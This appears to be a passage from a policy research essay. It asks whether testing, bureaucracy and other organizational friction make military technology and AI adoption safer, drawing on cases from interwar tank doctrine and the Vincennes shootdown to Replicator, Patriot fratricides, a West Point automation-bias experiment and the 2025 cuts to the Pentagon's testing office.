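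Kuo uses "rushed" to mean that scrutiny ended too early, however many years the whole process took. The British army, for example, spent most of two decades on its tank doctrine. Kuo also defends the officers who resist change, whom he prefers to call maintainers, and quotes an earlier study's view that "debate and resistance are required to separate the truly good from the merely new." This view is about as close as the research on military innovation comes to the safety hypothesis.

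After the First World War, Britain's empire covered a quarter of the world's land, but the British army shrank from 3.5 million men to 350,000 within about two years. The cabinet told the armed services to plan as if there would be no great war for ten years, and the army's budget fell by another quarter in the mid-1920s. Two military writers, J. F. C. Fuller and Basil Liddell Hart, responded by proposing fast formations made up almost entirely of tanks. They argued that these formations would win the next great war, police the empire and even break up riots with gas, and that they would be cheap because they would replace much of the infantry, artillery and cavalry. By 1918 the army had learned, through heavy losses, to attack with infantry, artillery and tanks working together, but Fuller and Liddell Hart treated most of that knowledge as obsolete.

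The army tested the idea in 1927, when it set an experimental mechanized force against an infantry division and a brigade of horsed cavalry, with some high ground as the objective. The infantry marched overnight and got there first. The next year a similar force, supported by a cavalry brigade, only managed a stalemate against the same infantry division, which now had some tanks and armoured cars. Money was so short that one experimental medium tank could cost more than the army's annual budget for experimenting with tanks.

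Liddell Hart concluded that the force had too few tanks and too many other vehicles. He later complained that umpires overrated anti-tank guns because the exercises represented them with flags, which are much cheaper than guns. The complaint had some merit, since any peacetime trial is artificial. But he had accepted the equally artificial exercises of 1927 as proof that a mechanized force could strike without fear of attack. Sir George Milne, the head of the army, told the experimental force in 1927 that it was working on "absolutely the right lines."

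In a 1934 British Army exercise, a mobile force of tanks, infantry and artillery had three days to break through an infantry division and destroy the supply and command centres behind it. The defenders got behind the force and blocked its retreat with mines and anti-tank guns. The tank officers blamed the defeat on the force's commander, George Lindsay, who wanted tanks to fight as part of a mixed division. The army then moved further towards the independent tank brigades that his rival Percy Hobart preferred. When the War Office sent an armoured force to Egypt soon afterwards, so many of its tracks broke that soldiers called it the "Mobile Farce". By 1939 the British armoured division had one infantry battalion, but four became standard during the war.

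In the naval gunnery dispute described earlier, the Washington Navy Yard ran a bad trial and got the wrong answer. The British tank trials were poor in many ways but gave useful warnings, which the people in charge explained away. More years of exercises probably would not have helped unless someone who took the results seriously had the power to change the design.

The Treaty of Versailles limited Germany's army to 100,000 men and banned it from having tanks, but the army had fewer commitments than Britain's and expected to rearm. Its officers also considered a radical idea, a guerrilla war to delay an invader, but dropped it after it failed in exercises between 1927 and 1929. They put tanks into divisions with infantry, artillery and engineers, and trained them all to fight together.

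The British and German armies met in the North African desert in February 1941. The British had more tanks, guns and infantry at the start of almost every battle, and open desert was the terrain tank enthusiasts had wanted. German units pushed their anti-tank guns forward and lured the British tanks into range. British artillery could have suppressed those guns, but it was usually too far back and had no standard method for supporting fast tanks. Two attempts to relieve the besieged port of Tobruk failed in 1941. A third succeeded with heavy tank losses, but the Germans took the port in June 1942.

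British commanders then went back to older methods. They concentrated their artillery, gave the infantry more anti-tank weapons and kept the tanks from charging. Before the second battle of El Alamein, in October 1942, they spent almost two months rehearsing an attack much like those of 1918. The opening bombardment destroyed up to half of the enemy's anti-tank guns. General Bernard Montgomery had predicted a battle of 10 to 12 days and told his medical services to prepare for 13,000 casualties. The battle lasted 12 days, and his army suffered 13,110 casualties.

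Kuo considers other explanations and finds them weaker. He argues that lack of money can't explain much by itself, because the Germans had even less experience with tanks. He also rejects the old story that British officers loved horses too much to mechanize, since every head of the army between the wars accepted mechanization. But the return to older methods before El Alamein coincided with changes in the commander, the supply of anti-tank weapons and the time available for training. The Germans also had better anti-tank guns throughout. Kuo acknowledges that the outcomes of battles have more than one cause, and that the German case does not directly test his theory. His account is persuasive because commanders at the time reached similar conclusions. Sir Claude Auchinleck, the British commander in the Middle East, blamed the June defeat partly on the tanks' failure to cooperate with infantry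 and artillery, and Rommel, his German opponent, noticed the same weakness.

### The Pentomic Army

In the late 1950s the US Army expected to fight on a nuclear battlefield. According to Army Times' *Should the Army bring back the pentomic division* (2025), planners needed to concentrate troops to win a battle, but a concentrated force would be an easy target for an atomic bomb. They decided to split each division into five self-contained battle groups that could assemble quickly to fight and then scatter.

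Only the 101st Airborne Division had the new structure when the Army decided to reorganize its other 18 divisions over two years. According to Time's *The Pentomic Division*, a report from the period, the tables listing the new units' people and equipment were "still being drawn up." The Army had something like a small first deployment, but it committed to the full one before it could have learned much from the first.

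The structure was hard to command. Each battle group's colonel had five to nine companies under him, compared with three to five for an ordinary battalion commander. That was more than most officers could keep track of, according to The National Interest's *How the U.S. Military Planned to Crush Russia*. Australia, Spain, Turkey and West Germany looked into the idea and dropped it within a few years. The US Army kept the divisions for about five years.

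*The U.S. Army Before Vietnam, 1953–1965*, an official history, describes an army that was losing money and soldiers after the Korean War while having to stay unusually ready for another war. These conditions fit a wicked mismatch well, and Kuo's dissertation, *Military Magic*, uses the Pentomic division and its successor as another test of his theory. But according to *A Tale of Two Armies*, historians disagree about whether the reorganization was a sincere but failed response to nuclear weapons or an attempt to compete with the other services for money and prestige. If it was the latter, some officers may have got what they wanted from a structure that didn't work, and better tests might not have changed their minds.

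No Pentomic division ever fought the war it was designed for, so the US Army's mistake led only to wasted money, wasted effort and disruption, and the Army had time to undo it. The British army discovered its mistake in battle. The US Army avoided this more through luck than through any checks on the design, since the divisions would have been in place if war had broken out in 1959.

### Weapons that came too early or too late

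*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) gives several examples of haste. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, wants the Pentagon to adopt AI faster but thinks some obstacles are worth keeping. During the Second World War, the United States rushed the B-29 bomber into production before finishing its tests, and engine problems destroyed more of the planes than enemy fire did. In Vietnam, rapid fielding left marines with an M16 rifle that was highly prone to failure. In the early 2000s, the Army issued soldiers untested body armour.

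Of these cases, the rifle is the clearest evidence for more testing. An army that already has a working rifle loses fairly little by testing a new one for another year, and a jam in a firefight can kill the person holding it. The B-29 is harder to judge because a comparison of engine losses with combat losses depends on how dangerous the enemy was as well as how bad the engines were. It also leaves out how another year without the bomber would have affected the war. Commanders could have known about every engine fault and still sensibly decided to fly.

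*On Optimism About New Military Technologies* traces part of this excessive optimism to ordinary incentives. The services compete for money, and managers who want resources for their programmes tend to promise too much. The paper proposes independent reviews, staged investment and more local experiments. These incentives complicate Kuo's theory because they suggest that officers can read the evidence too favourably even without a crisis, and that a wicked mismatch may only worsen a common habit.

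Mine-resistant vehicles are the strongest case for moving fast. As the threat from roadside bombs grew in Iraq, troops sent urgent requests for vehicles that could withstand them. Steckler writes that delays of several years led to the deaths of hundreds of soldiers and marines. That figure is an estimate, since nobody can know exactly who would have survived in a different vehicle. But even if it is only roughly right, those deaths would outweigh the harm from most faults that testers might have found in a truck. Troops also faced a known danger every day in the vehicles they already had. In the terms of the last section's invented example, each month of waiting did great harm, so the best release date would have been early.

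A delay can also include both careful testing and bureaucratic quarrels. Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, describes how early laser-guided bombs worked in Vietnam well before the military used them widely. Long test cycles, disputes between the services, and slow changes in doctrine held them back. Anyone defending the delay would have to separate the months testers spent improving the bombs from the months the services spent arguing over them.

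### Long programmes

The US Navy moved quickly at first on the MQ-8C Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter for surveillance and targeting. It received an urgent request in 2011 and gave Northrop Grumman a $262 million contract in 2012, and the aircraft flew in 2013. Six years of further development and safety assessments followed before the Navy cleared it for operations in 2019. Accidents in 2020 grounded the fleet for months, and in 2024 the Navy decided to get rid of it.

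Six years of assessment did not prevent the accidents, though there might have been many more without it. The grounding was also a form of screening, since it took the aircraft out of use while people found out what was wrong. Still, the urgent request took eight years to fill, and the Navy gave up the helicopter five years later. Long programmes can also last because nobody wants to report that they are failing, which is how Steckler explains the Army's decade of pairing Apache helicopters with Shadow drones.

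The American missile defence system THAAD (Terminal High Altitude Area Defense) is a better argument for testing. Lockheed won the contract in 1992 and began tests in 1995, but the missiles failed for years. Lockheed told Congress that rushed development and poor quality control were to blame. Testing exposed the faults and kept the system out of service until it worked, which took until 2008. American forces in the Middle East now depend on it, though it still failed tests as recently as 2020, after software upgrades.

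Years to deployment alone are a poor measure of how much screening a weapon has had. THAAD's engineers hurried at the beginning, and the programme then took 16 years to field a system. British tank doctrine also took a long time and still lacked proper scrutiny. A study that sorted weapons into "fast" and "slow" by years to deployment would put both in the wrong group.

### Vincennes and Patriot

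Some of the worst failures happen after a system has gone through the usual procedures. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an attacker and shot it down, killing 290 civilians. The ship carried Aegis, a system that combines radar with missile control. According to Kreps, investigators concluded that Aegis had performed as designed but that its operators had misread ambiguous signals under stress. The investigators linked this to poor preparation for situations in which information is incomplete or confusing.

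The crew needed practice at making decisions while frightened and short of time, with displays that could be read in more than one way, and more trials of the radar would not have given them that. Kreps argues that such training depends partly on time, because operators rehearse fewer situations when a military deploys a system sooner. That is plausible, but the Vincennes shows that even an established system can reach combat before its operators have had this practice. Someone also has to think of the confusing situation beforehand and include it in the exercise, which nobody had done at Three Mile Island.

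The machine was working and the people drew the wrong conclusion from it, so the case also doesn't fit the usual picture of automation bias. The aircraft was lost even though a human made the final decision.

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), by Paul Scharre, notes that humans were "in the loop" both times, meaning they took part in the decision to fire. But automation had contributed to their failure to understand how the system worked. An operator in that position can approve or refuse a shot but has little basis for choosing. Patriot had been in regular use for years by then, so the problem wasn't that the Army had rushed an untested prototype into service.

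After the second incident, the US military effectively took Patriot offline for the rest of the invasion. Scharre calls this loss of trust even more catastrophic than the shootdowns. That seems too strong without evidence that enemy missiles or aircraft did more damage because Patriot was off. If the threat from the air was small by then, switching it off was a sensible way to protect friendly pilots. Against an enemy with many missiles, commanders would have faced a much worse choice, because switching Patriot off to protect pilots would have exposed the people it defended.

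The episode also weakens the idea that skipping preparation saves time. In the middle of a campaign, the Army lost the use of Patriot, a working air defence system. Better training beforehand might have let it keep the system running. Officers who want to adopt automated systems quickly therefore have a reason to care about training, even apart from accidents.

Both cases support a narrower version of the safety hypothesis. Training operators on situations in which a system can mislead them could plausibly have prevented either accident, but there is little reason to think another approval before purchase would have. The cases also show that a failure rate measured only at the end of procurement would miss some of the deaths that matter most.

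### What the cases can prove

Writers choose cases that make good stories. A bomber with burning engines or a shot-down airliner gets an inquiry and later a chapter in a book, while a fault found and fixed during testing gets a line in a test report. Nobody has counted the accidents that delay prevented or the quick adoptions that worked. Kreps mentions one such adoption that led to no inquiry, in which soldiers in the 1990s informally began using commercial satellite-navigation devices, without the usual training or maintenance arrangements, and found them useful.

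The same piece of history can support opposite lessons. Kuo uses interwar tanks to warn against too much change, while Jensen, Whyte and Cuomo (2023), in *The Future of Algorithmic Warfare*, use them to warn against too little, because armies added tanks to infantry units when they should have created new armoured formations. They don't name an army, so they may have a different one in mind, and both lessons could be right in different countries. But readers will remember whichever story fits the worry they started with, whether that was bureaucracy or haste. Tuck (2023), who teaches strategy at King's College London, thinks this is a general weakness of military history. People explain defeats by saying that the losers clung to an old model of war and the winners grasped the new one, which makes innovation look more reliable than it is.

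The cases also involve different kinds of harm. Kuo measures whether an army achieved its missions with acceptable losses. The safety hypothesis is mainly about serious unintended harm, such as a missile that hits an airliner. A doctrine can lead to defeat without causing accidents, so the British defeats show that ignoring warnings is dangerous but are weak evidence of how often a weapon will misfire or hit the wrong target.

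War further complicates the comparison because militaries at war adopt weapons faster and use them in more dangerous conditions. Suppose, hypothetically, that one new system in five fails badly in wartime and one in twenty in peacetime, no matter how quickly it is adopted or how carefully it is tested. If most fast adoptions happen in war and most slow ones in peace, fast adoptions will fail more often overall, even though speed isn't the cause.

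| | Fast adoptions | Slow adoptions |
|---|---|---|
| In wartime | 16 of 80 fail | 4 of 20 fail |
| In peacetime | 1 of 20 fails | 4 of 80 fail |
| All together | 17 of 100 fail | 8 of 100 fail |

The bottom row alone would wrongly suggest that fast adoption doubles the risk. Comparisons can also make slowness look useless or even harmful, because hard projects take longer and programmes like Fire Scout may do badly because of their difficulty. Careful people may also move slowly and make fewer mistakes. Tuck cites the psychologist Dietrich Dörner's research on failure, which linked better results with making fewer changes, asking "why" more often and testing ideas more rigorously. If the questions and tests produced the better results, making a careless organization wait would achieve little.

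These problems weaken the detailed histories less. A historian can trace a warning from an exercise in 1934 to a battle in 1942 and see who dismissed it along the way. That is decent evidence of how a particular check failed, as the THAAD trials are of a check that worked. But a handful of such histories can't show how often delay helps, or whether it helps more often than it gets people killed.

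A fair comparison would start with every system that a military considered adopting over some period, including those it cancelled and those that worked without attracting attention. Researchers would match systems that did similar jobs, were about equally hard to build and went into similar fighting. For each system, they would record what reviewers found, whether the findings led to design changes, and how much practice operators had with things going wrong. They would estimate the harm caused by delay from the losses of units still waiting for a system.

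The best evidence would come from cases where something unrelated to a system's danger determined how much scrutiny it got. If a rule required full trials only for equipment above a certain price, researchers could compare systems priced just above the limit with those just below it. But manufacturers might lower a price to avoid the trials, and those with the most to hide would have the most reason to do so.

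Rare disasters would still be hard to study. If one deployment in a thousand ends in a disaster like the shooting down of Flight 655, a comparison of 100 heavily tested systems with 100 lightly tested ones would find no disaster in either group about four times in five. Researchers would have to rely on smaller failures and near misses, which people in military organizations have often had good reason not to report.

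## Does friction still slow military AI?

The US Army took twelve years to replace a fitness test of push-ups, sit-ups and a two-mile run. It began work on a new test in 2013, tried one out from 2017, made it official in 2022 and replaced it with another in 2025. Steckler uses this example to suggest that changing how the Army fights will be much harder. Delay evidently has little to do with how dangerous a change is, since a new fitness test poses little danger.

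Military AI faces similar delays wherever no one has removed the obstacles to it. Steckler, who now works at GovAI, an AI policy research organization, drew on his own service and on interviews with Pentagon officials, Ukrainian soldiers, drone makers and academics. His main case was autonomous drones, and he grouped the obstacles into eight barriers.

| Barrier | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
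| Technical problems | Whether the AI works well enough | The best object-recognition models that fit on small devices do about 30 percent worse than laboratory versions |
| Cultural inertia | Resistance from people inside | In 2016 an Army general argued that too many drones would start to take away from crewed aircraft |
| Bureaucratic processes | Contracts, approvals and the division of work | One office managed a drone while another managed its munition |
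| Political obstacles | Congress, voters, companies and campaigners | Congress has repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an ageing surveillance drone |
| Industrial challenges | Factories, parts and labour | American drone makers rely on China for batteries and rare earth minerals |
| Testing and evaluation | Trials before wide use | Testing takes up 21 percent of development costs for fixed-wing aircraft |
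| Integration | Doctrine, training and fitting a tool into a unit | Operators of the Army's larger drones train for at least a year before flying real missions |
| Oversight | Human decisions during a mission | Pilots waited about five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s, and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s |

Technical and industrial problems aren't organizational friction, because the Pentagon would face them even if it had no procedures. Political obstacles also come mostly from outside the military. Of the remaining obstacles, testing, training and human approval of strikes can stop an unsafe tool or an unsafe use of one, while culture and bureaucracy do so mainly by luck. Steckler makes roughly the same distinction. He would keep and modernize testing and oversight, and he wants the Pentagon to cut through much of the rest.

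His method is better for explaining delay than for measuring it. He doesn't count how many AI tools the Pentagon considered, fielded or stopped for a good reason. People who build and fly drones will also remember frustrating delays more readily than the accidents that delays prevented. And he says drones are among the hardest kinds of AI to adopt, so focusing on them makes friction look stronger than it is for other tools.

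### Replicator

In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field several thousand cheap, expendable autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that when the deadline came, current and former officials put the number delivered in the hundreds. The programme's defenders point out that thousands more were on contract, and MeriTalk described the result as major progress. The Pentagon keeps the exact number secret, according to The Washington Times (2025), and has since moved the programme to a new group under Special Operations Command.

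Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defence, tried to avoid what she called "new bureaucracy" by paying for Replicator out of the armed services' existing budgets, so the programme still had to go through the services' own bureaucracy. Two officials who worked on it told Steckler that the services insisted on their usual contracts because the money ran through them. A committee of the services chose the aircraft, and some of its officers may have lacked the technical knowledge to choose well. Weak American manufacturing also held the numbers down. Hicks has since given her own account, and *Move Fast and Scale*, by Hicks and Sherman, draws lessons from it about setting goals and aligning incentives.

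Most of the drones that arrived were Switchblades, which circle until an operator finds a target and then crash into it. Each cost about $100,000, while most expendable drones in Ukraine cost under $1,000. The Switchblade also performed badly in Ukraine because its initial testing had not prepared it for jamming and other electronic warfare there. So the contracts and committees limited the number of drones but didn't catch a serious weakness in the main one. This was more a failure of performance than of safety, since a drone that fails under jamming mostly wastes money and leaves its target intact. But a process that missed a fault this serious probably wouldn't have caught a more dangerous one.

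Steckler doesn't name any American losses from the shortfall. The missing thousands of systems could have mattered a great deal in a war. As things turned out, Replicator's delay did little visible harm or good.

### Apaches and Shadows

The Army's attempt to pair helicopters with drones began well. *Army Aviation's Wasted Decade* (Steckler, 2026) traces it to a 2006 deployment to Iraq. According to the colonel who commanded the brigade, helicopters working with drones succeeded in up to 95 percent of missions, compared with 80 percent when either worked alone. The deployed task force experimented constantly and upgraded its equipment as it went.

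In 2014 the Army began putting Apache attack helicopters and Shadow reconnaissance drones under one command, mainly to fill the gap left by a retiring scout helicopter. The Shadow was familiar, and its maker had designed it to work with the Apache. But it took a long time to launch and couldn't fly in wind and rain that an Apache could handle. Apache crews already had more work than they could comfortably manage, and now they also had to troubleshoot a faulty drone link. A former Shadow operator told Steckler that infantry units had valued the Shadow, while aviation units saw it as "just a liability."

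Some units responded by leaving their Shadows at home when they went to war. A company commander explained that his unit had more reliable and more lethal alternatives where it was going. This was close to a best case for refusal by users, because the faults were real and the unit could safely do without the drone. Yet the programme ran until 2025 and cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Officers won promotion by persisting and reporting success, and junior leaders had no good way to report that the idea wasn't working. The Army named Steckler's own squadron its top aviation battalion in 2021, partly for its commitment to the pairing. The Army was still publishing papers praising the pairing in 2024, months after announcing that it would end the programme.

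In this case, friction mostly delayed the end of a bad idea. The same habits and reporting lines that slow a new tool's adoption can keep it in service afterward, which the safety hypothesis tends to overlook. This weakens the case for small first deployments, which protect people only if somebody can end them. An AI tool that gives poor advice could also stay in service for years while its users quietly ignore it and their commanders report progress.

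### The captain who waited

In 2024, while the US Navy was fighting Houthi militants from Yemen, a warship captain put off installing an AI-based software update, unsure about using the system in combat. Steckler, who heard the story from an official working on AI, takes it as a sign that people don't trust a tool when they have no doctrine or training for it.

This is the closest of his cases to screening. The captain had working software that the crew knew, and he would have been changing it while the ship was under fire. Waiting for a quieter moment was sensible even if the update was flawless.

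Nobody has said whether it was. If the update would have helped the ship spot missiles sooner, the delay put the crew in unnecessary danger. The captain apparently had no test results or training to go on and relied on general caution, which would have delayed a good update as much as a bad one. The delay would have been useful if the crew had used it to learn the new system, but Steckler doesn't say whether they did.

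### What gets through

Friction slows AI less when it consists only of software. Such AI needs no factory or airfield, costs less to test, and is supervised much more lightly if it doesn't fire anything. Steckler finds these tools easier to build and scale, though institutional habit, unreliable models and shortages of computing power still hinder them. Consistent with this, the American military uses AI mostly to help people sort data for intelligence, targeting and logistics, while its drones still need a good deal of piloting.

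Friction therefore delays tools largely according to how much hardware they need, which is a poor guide to how much harm they can do. A small drone can attack one target at a time, while a program that recommends targets can influence hundreds of strikes, as Maven did in the Iran war, and can reach a new headquarters as soon as somebody there has an account. If friction mainly screened tools for risk, the targeting program would be delayed longer than the drone.

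Steckler would reply that people don't use software they don't trust, however easy it is to get. That is often true of a tool that is awkward or visibly wrong. But if a fluent tool saves an analyst three hours a day, the analyst may trust it long before there is good reason to.

### Four routes into a unit

Kreps looks at the same question from the user's perspective and describes four ways AI reaches military units, only one of which goes through the kind of programme Steckler studied.

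Sanctioned programmes, which have senior backing and their own money, can also be quick. Maven went from training its algorithms to live use in under a year. Militaries also introduce AI through exercises. At Talisman Sabre, a large allied exercise in 2025, forces tried out software that combines data from many sensors to help commanders decide. Exercises let people learn while little is at stake, but without a determined enemy, a tool can look readier than it is.

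Software can also change after it is in service. Ukraine's Delta system, which combines drone, satellite and sensor data into one picture, received updates within days while units were using it in combat. The version in use soon differed from the one originally approved. If the updates mostly repair faults, updating software during use may well be safer than waiting.

The remaining route is the hardest to see. Soldiers and staff officers pick up commercial or open-source tools on their own, such as a language model to draft intelligence summaries, and nobody checks the tools for security or reliability. Kreps compares this to Ukrainian soldiers coordinating through messaging apps because the apps were convenient. The apps encrypted the messages but still leaked who was talking to whom, and captured phones revealed more. In September 2024 the Ukrainian government banned one of them, Telegram,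 from state-issued devices, warning that Russia could use it to track movements and adjust missile strikes.

Delay can therefore do harm even when an official tool isn't urgently needed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 units want AI to help them write reports. If all of them got an imperfect official tool today, two would have a serious leak within a year. If approval takes a year, some units will use a public chatbot while they wait, and one in ten of those will have a serious leak. The delay reduces serious leaks only if fewer than 20 units use the chatbot.

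Nobody knows how many soldiers use unapproved AI models, so Kreps's case rests on common sense and an analogy with messaging apps. It is still plausible, because anyone with a phone can reach a chatbot. She proposes supplying approved tools for common tasks and having units report any others they use, so that commanders at least know about them. Reporting will work only if soldiers can admit to using a forbidden tool without being punished.

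Unsanctioned use also makes the evidence less reliable. If a unit makes a mistake with an unapproved AI tool, the official record may list only human error. A military with strict approvals could then appear to have very few AI accidents.

### Is the military an exception?

The best-known argument that AI will spread slowly outside the military is Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, for reasons much like Ding and Dafoe's. They expect dangerous uses to spread slowest, because complex models are hard to test. For example, one company's tool for detecting sepsis seemed accurate in internal checks but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Its training data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which showed that the doctor suspected an infection.

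Narayanan and Kapoor also think this slowness protects people. They argue that an AI system has to do well at less important decisions before an organization lets it make important ones, and that a system that behaves recklessly will fail early. This is very close to the safety hypothesis, but they leave military AI out of their analysis, citing "classified capabilities and unique dynamics."

In *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology*, Sullivan (2026), who teaches law at West Point, the US Army academy, argues that three conditions weaken the friction that usually slows adoption. Rivalry rewards whoever adopts first, even when nobody is sure that the technology works. Other people, including taxpayers and civilians near a target, bear much of the harm when it fails. And secrecy hides mistakes that a judge or a customer would expose in civilian life. An analyst who picks the wrong building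 as a target may never find out, whereas a lawyer who files a chatbot's invented citations soon hears about it from the court.

Sullivan's argument about civilians doesn't depend on the AI making errors. He says AI tools helped Israel go from identifying 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 a day. The law of war prohibits strikes expected to cause excessive harm to civilians, but it judges each strike separately and sets no limit on the total harm. If a tool finds many more lawful targets, many more civilians can die without anyone breaking this rule. Testing the tool for accuracy would not prevent these deaths, and better accuracy might make them happen faster.

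Sullivan disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor less than it seems. Narayanan and Kapoor say that companies race to the bottom on safety when others bear the harm from accidents, and that regulation stops the race by making companies bear it. Sullivan describes an institution that such regulation hardly reaches. But he goes too far when he says that military AI is in "a full sprint" compared with civilian life. Much of his evidence concerns software and spending, such as contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies at once. Replicator did not move that fast, and the armies in Ding and Dafoe's history took decades to adopt electricity even though they had deadly rivals.

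Steckler and Sullivan can both be right because they describe different kinds of friction. Steckler's bureaucrats and committees are slow whether or not a tool is dangerous. The kinds of friction Sullivan finds missing, such as lawsuits, lost customers and outside critics, arise in response to harm. If this is correct, the military has plenty of friction but unusually little of the kind that increases after something goes wrong.

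### Would commanders refuse bad tools anyway?

A simple reply to Sullivan is that soldiers don't want equipment that fails. Horowitz writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), which is mainly about nuclear weapons, that "militaries want their systems to work." A system with large safety flaws doesn't work well, so officers have their own reasons to test it and keep control of it. Horowitz says the difficulty of validating AI in critical systems is already a key obstacle to its adoption in the American military. Steckler agrees that even in a total war, commanders would not accept equipment that put their own troops at unacceptable risk, but he also mentions the M16 rifle and untested body armour, which suggest that armies sometimes accept such equipment.

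Horowitz doesn't think self-interest always works. He describes a common cycle in which people first expect too much of a technology, then trust it too little after some disappointments, and finally learn what it can do. In the early period, a commander may want a reliable tool but mistakenly believe that an unreliable one is reliable. Distrust also leads to deaths. Union generals in the American Civil War stuck with muzzle-loading rifles when better ones were available, and their army probably fought worse as a result.

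Depending on a state's situation, self-interest could also push it towards riskier automation. A nuclear power that is confident it could strike back after an attack has little reason to gamble on automated warning. One that fears losing its weapons or leaders in a first strike, as North Korea or Pakistan might, could find the gamble attractive. Horowitz adds that autocrats who distrust their officers may prefer machines to people who could disobey orders.

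The reply is strongest where a failure is obvious and hurts the person who chose the tool. A Shadow that couldn't take off in the rain was easy to reject. The reply is much weaker for a tool that misidentifies people on the ground, because commanders can't refuse a tool over mistakes they never learn about. Sullivan cites military researchers who found that misidentification caused about half of all incidents of civilian harm between 2007 and 2012, and that people's tendency to see what they expected was a recurring problem.

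### Training as protection

If the tools are coming anyway, much depends on whether their users notice bad advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested this with West Point cadets in *What is Human in Judgment?*. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course, and 236 took part. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under with some university education, drawn from a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries that two of the researchers had run in 2022.

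Each participant had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with a limit of ten or seven seconds and part of the aircraft hidden. In most of these rounds, they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI or a human analyst, whether it was right, and whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing" or was still in testing. The main results come from the five easier rounds, in which people could check the advice against the picture.

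| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, as a share of easy rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Predicted chance of following the AI when it was wrong, after statistical adjustment | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice, as a share of easy rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets fell for wrong advice less than half as often, and this comparison may understate their resistance. Wrong advice can mislead only people whose first answer was right. If the cadets outscored the others by as much in these rounds as in practice, they had more chances to be misled.

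The figures for rejecting good advice are much less useful. Kahn and colleagues conclude from them that both groups were equally reluctant to accept correct recommendations. But the cadets' percentages are out of 516 rounds, nearly all the easy rounds in which cadets got AI advice (236 cadets times five rounds times four ninths is about 524). Roughly half of those rounds had correct advice, so the 229 counted rejections would mean that cadets turned down almost nine in ten correct recommendations. The count probably includes many rounds in which the cadet had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. The researchers acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust from confidence in one's own answer.

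More research on distrust of automated systems would be useful, because distrust can be as deadly as overconfidence. Kahn and colleagues cite the Vincennes, where by their account Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the identification.

It is also unclear what made the cadets better. They take courses on warfighting and on working with AI, and the researchers think that training is a likely cause. But the cadets were also much better at recognizing aircraft to begin with, while the public did barely better than chance during practice, so the cadets may have needed less advice. The adjusted figures account for practice scores and knowledge of AI, but the two surveys were three years apart, and nobody compared cadets who had taken the courses with cadets who hadn't. The experiment also couldn't detect the other common form of automation bias,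 in which people miss a danger because the machine gave no warning.

The best sign of the cadets' good judgement is that they responded to what they were told about the adviser's testing. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when told it had been extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when told it was still in testing. The public hardly distinguished between the two, at 11.7 and 11.4 percent. A military should want officers who pay attention to testing, but those officers depend on the testing being honest. In the experiment, what participants were told about testing had no bearing on whether the advice was right. With a real tool, an impressive but empty test report would mislead these officers more than those who ignore testing.

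Even trained users may make more mistakes in total if a faster system gives them more decisions to make. If users with no special training face 100 wrong recommendations and follow 18.2 percent of them, they make about 18 mistakes. If trained users follow only 8.3 percent, but a faster system gives them 1,000 wrong recommendations, they make 83. The cadets were also sitting safely at a screen for about 12 minutes, and an officer on a long night shift during a war may not do as well.

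## What happens when leaders remove the barriers on purpose?

Since May 2025 the US government has been ordering the removal of friction from its own military. If friction works as a safety measure, removing it should lead to more deployments and more failures per deployment. This is the closest thing to a test of the safety hypothesis, but the effects are hard to isolate because officials changed several rules within eighteen months while AI models were improving. The United States also went to war with Iran in February 2026, which would probably have caused more accidents under any rules.

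### Fewer testers

Congress created the Pentagon's operational testing office in 1983, partly in response to the M16's failures in Vietnam. The office oversees the trials that the armed services run on their own weapons and reports to Congress on the results. In a memo of May 27, 2025, defence secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and gave officials a week to end its contractor support. He wrote in the memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, that an internal review had found the office had "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions", and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

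In a letter published in August, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross put the cuts at about 74 percent of staff and almost 80 percent of the budget (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). Other counts of the staff cut differ, partly because the affected office had filled only 106 of its 126 authorized civilian posts, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

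The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the effects of the cuts in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The number of programmes on the Pentagon testing office's oversight list fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Some left for ordinary reasons, such as finishing their trials or being cancelled. A weapon that leaves the list can still be tested, but the service that wants it then has more say over whether the trials are hard enough. *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, by POGO, a group that campaigns against government waste, notes that the Army's new rifle was among the programmes that left.

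The remaining staff told the auditors that they had taken on more programmes, some in fields they didn't know, and mentioned electronic warfare as a gap. Electronic warfare testing had failed to prepare the Switchblade drone for Ukraine. The staff also lost access to test data for about two months because the contractor that held it had stopped work.

The office has since regained some people, and by January 2026 it had 45 authorized civilian posts. Its cyber team had fallen from 10 posts to 5 but was back to 9, while its land warfare team had fallen from 19 to 4 and recovered only to 5. But Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office closed its emerging technologies directorate.

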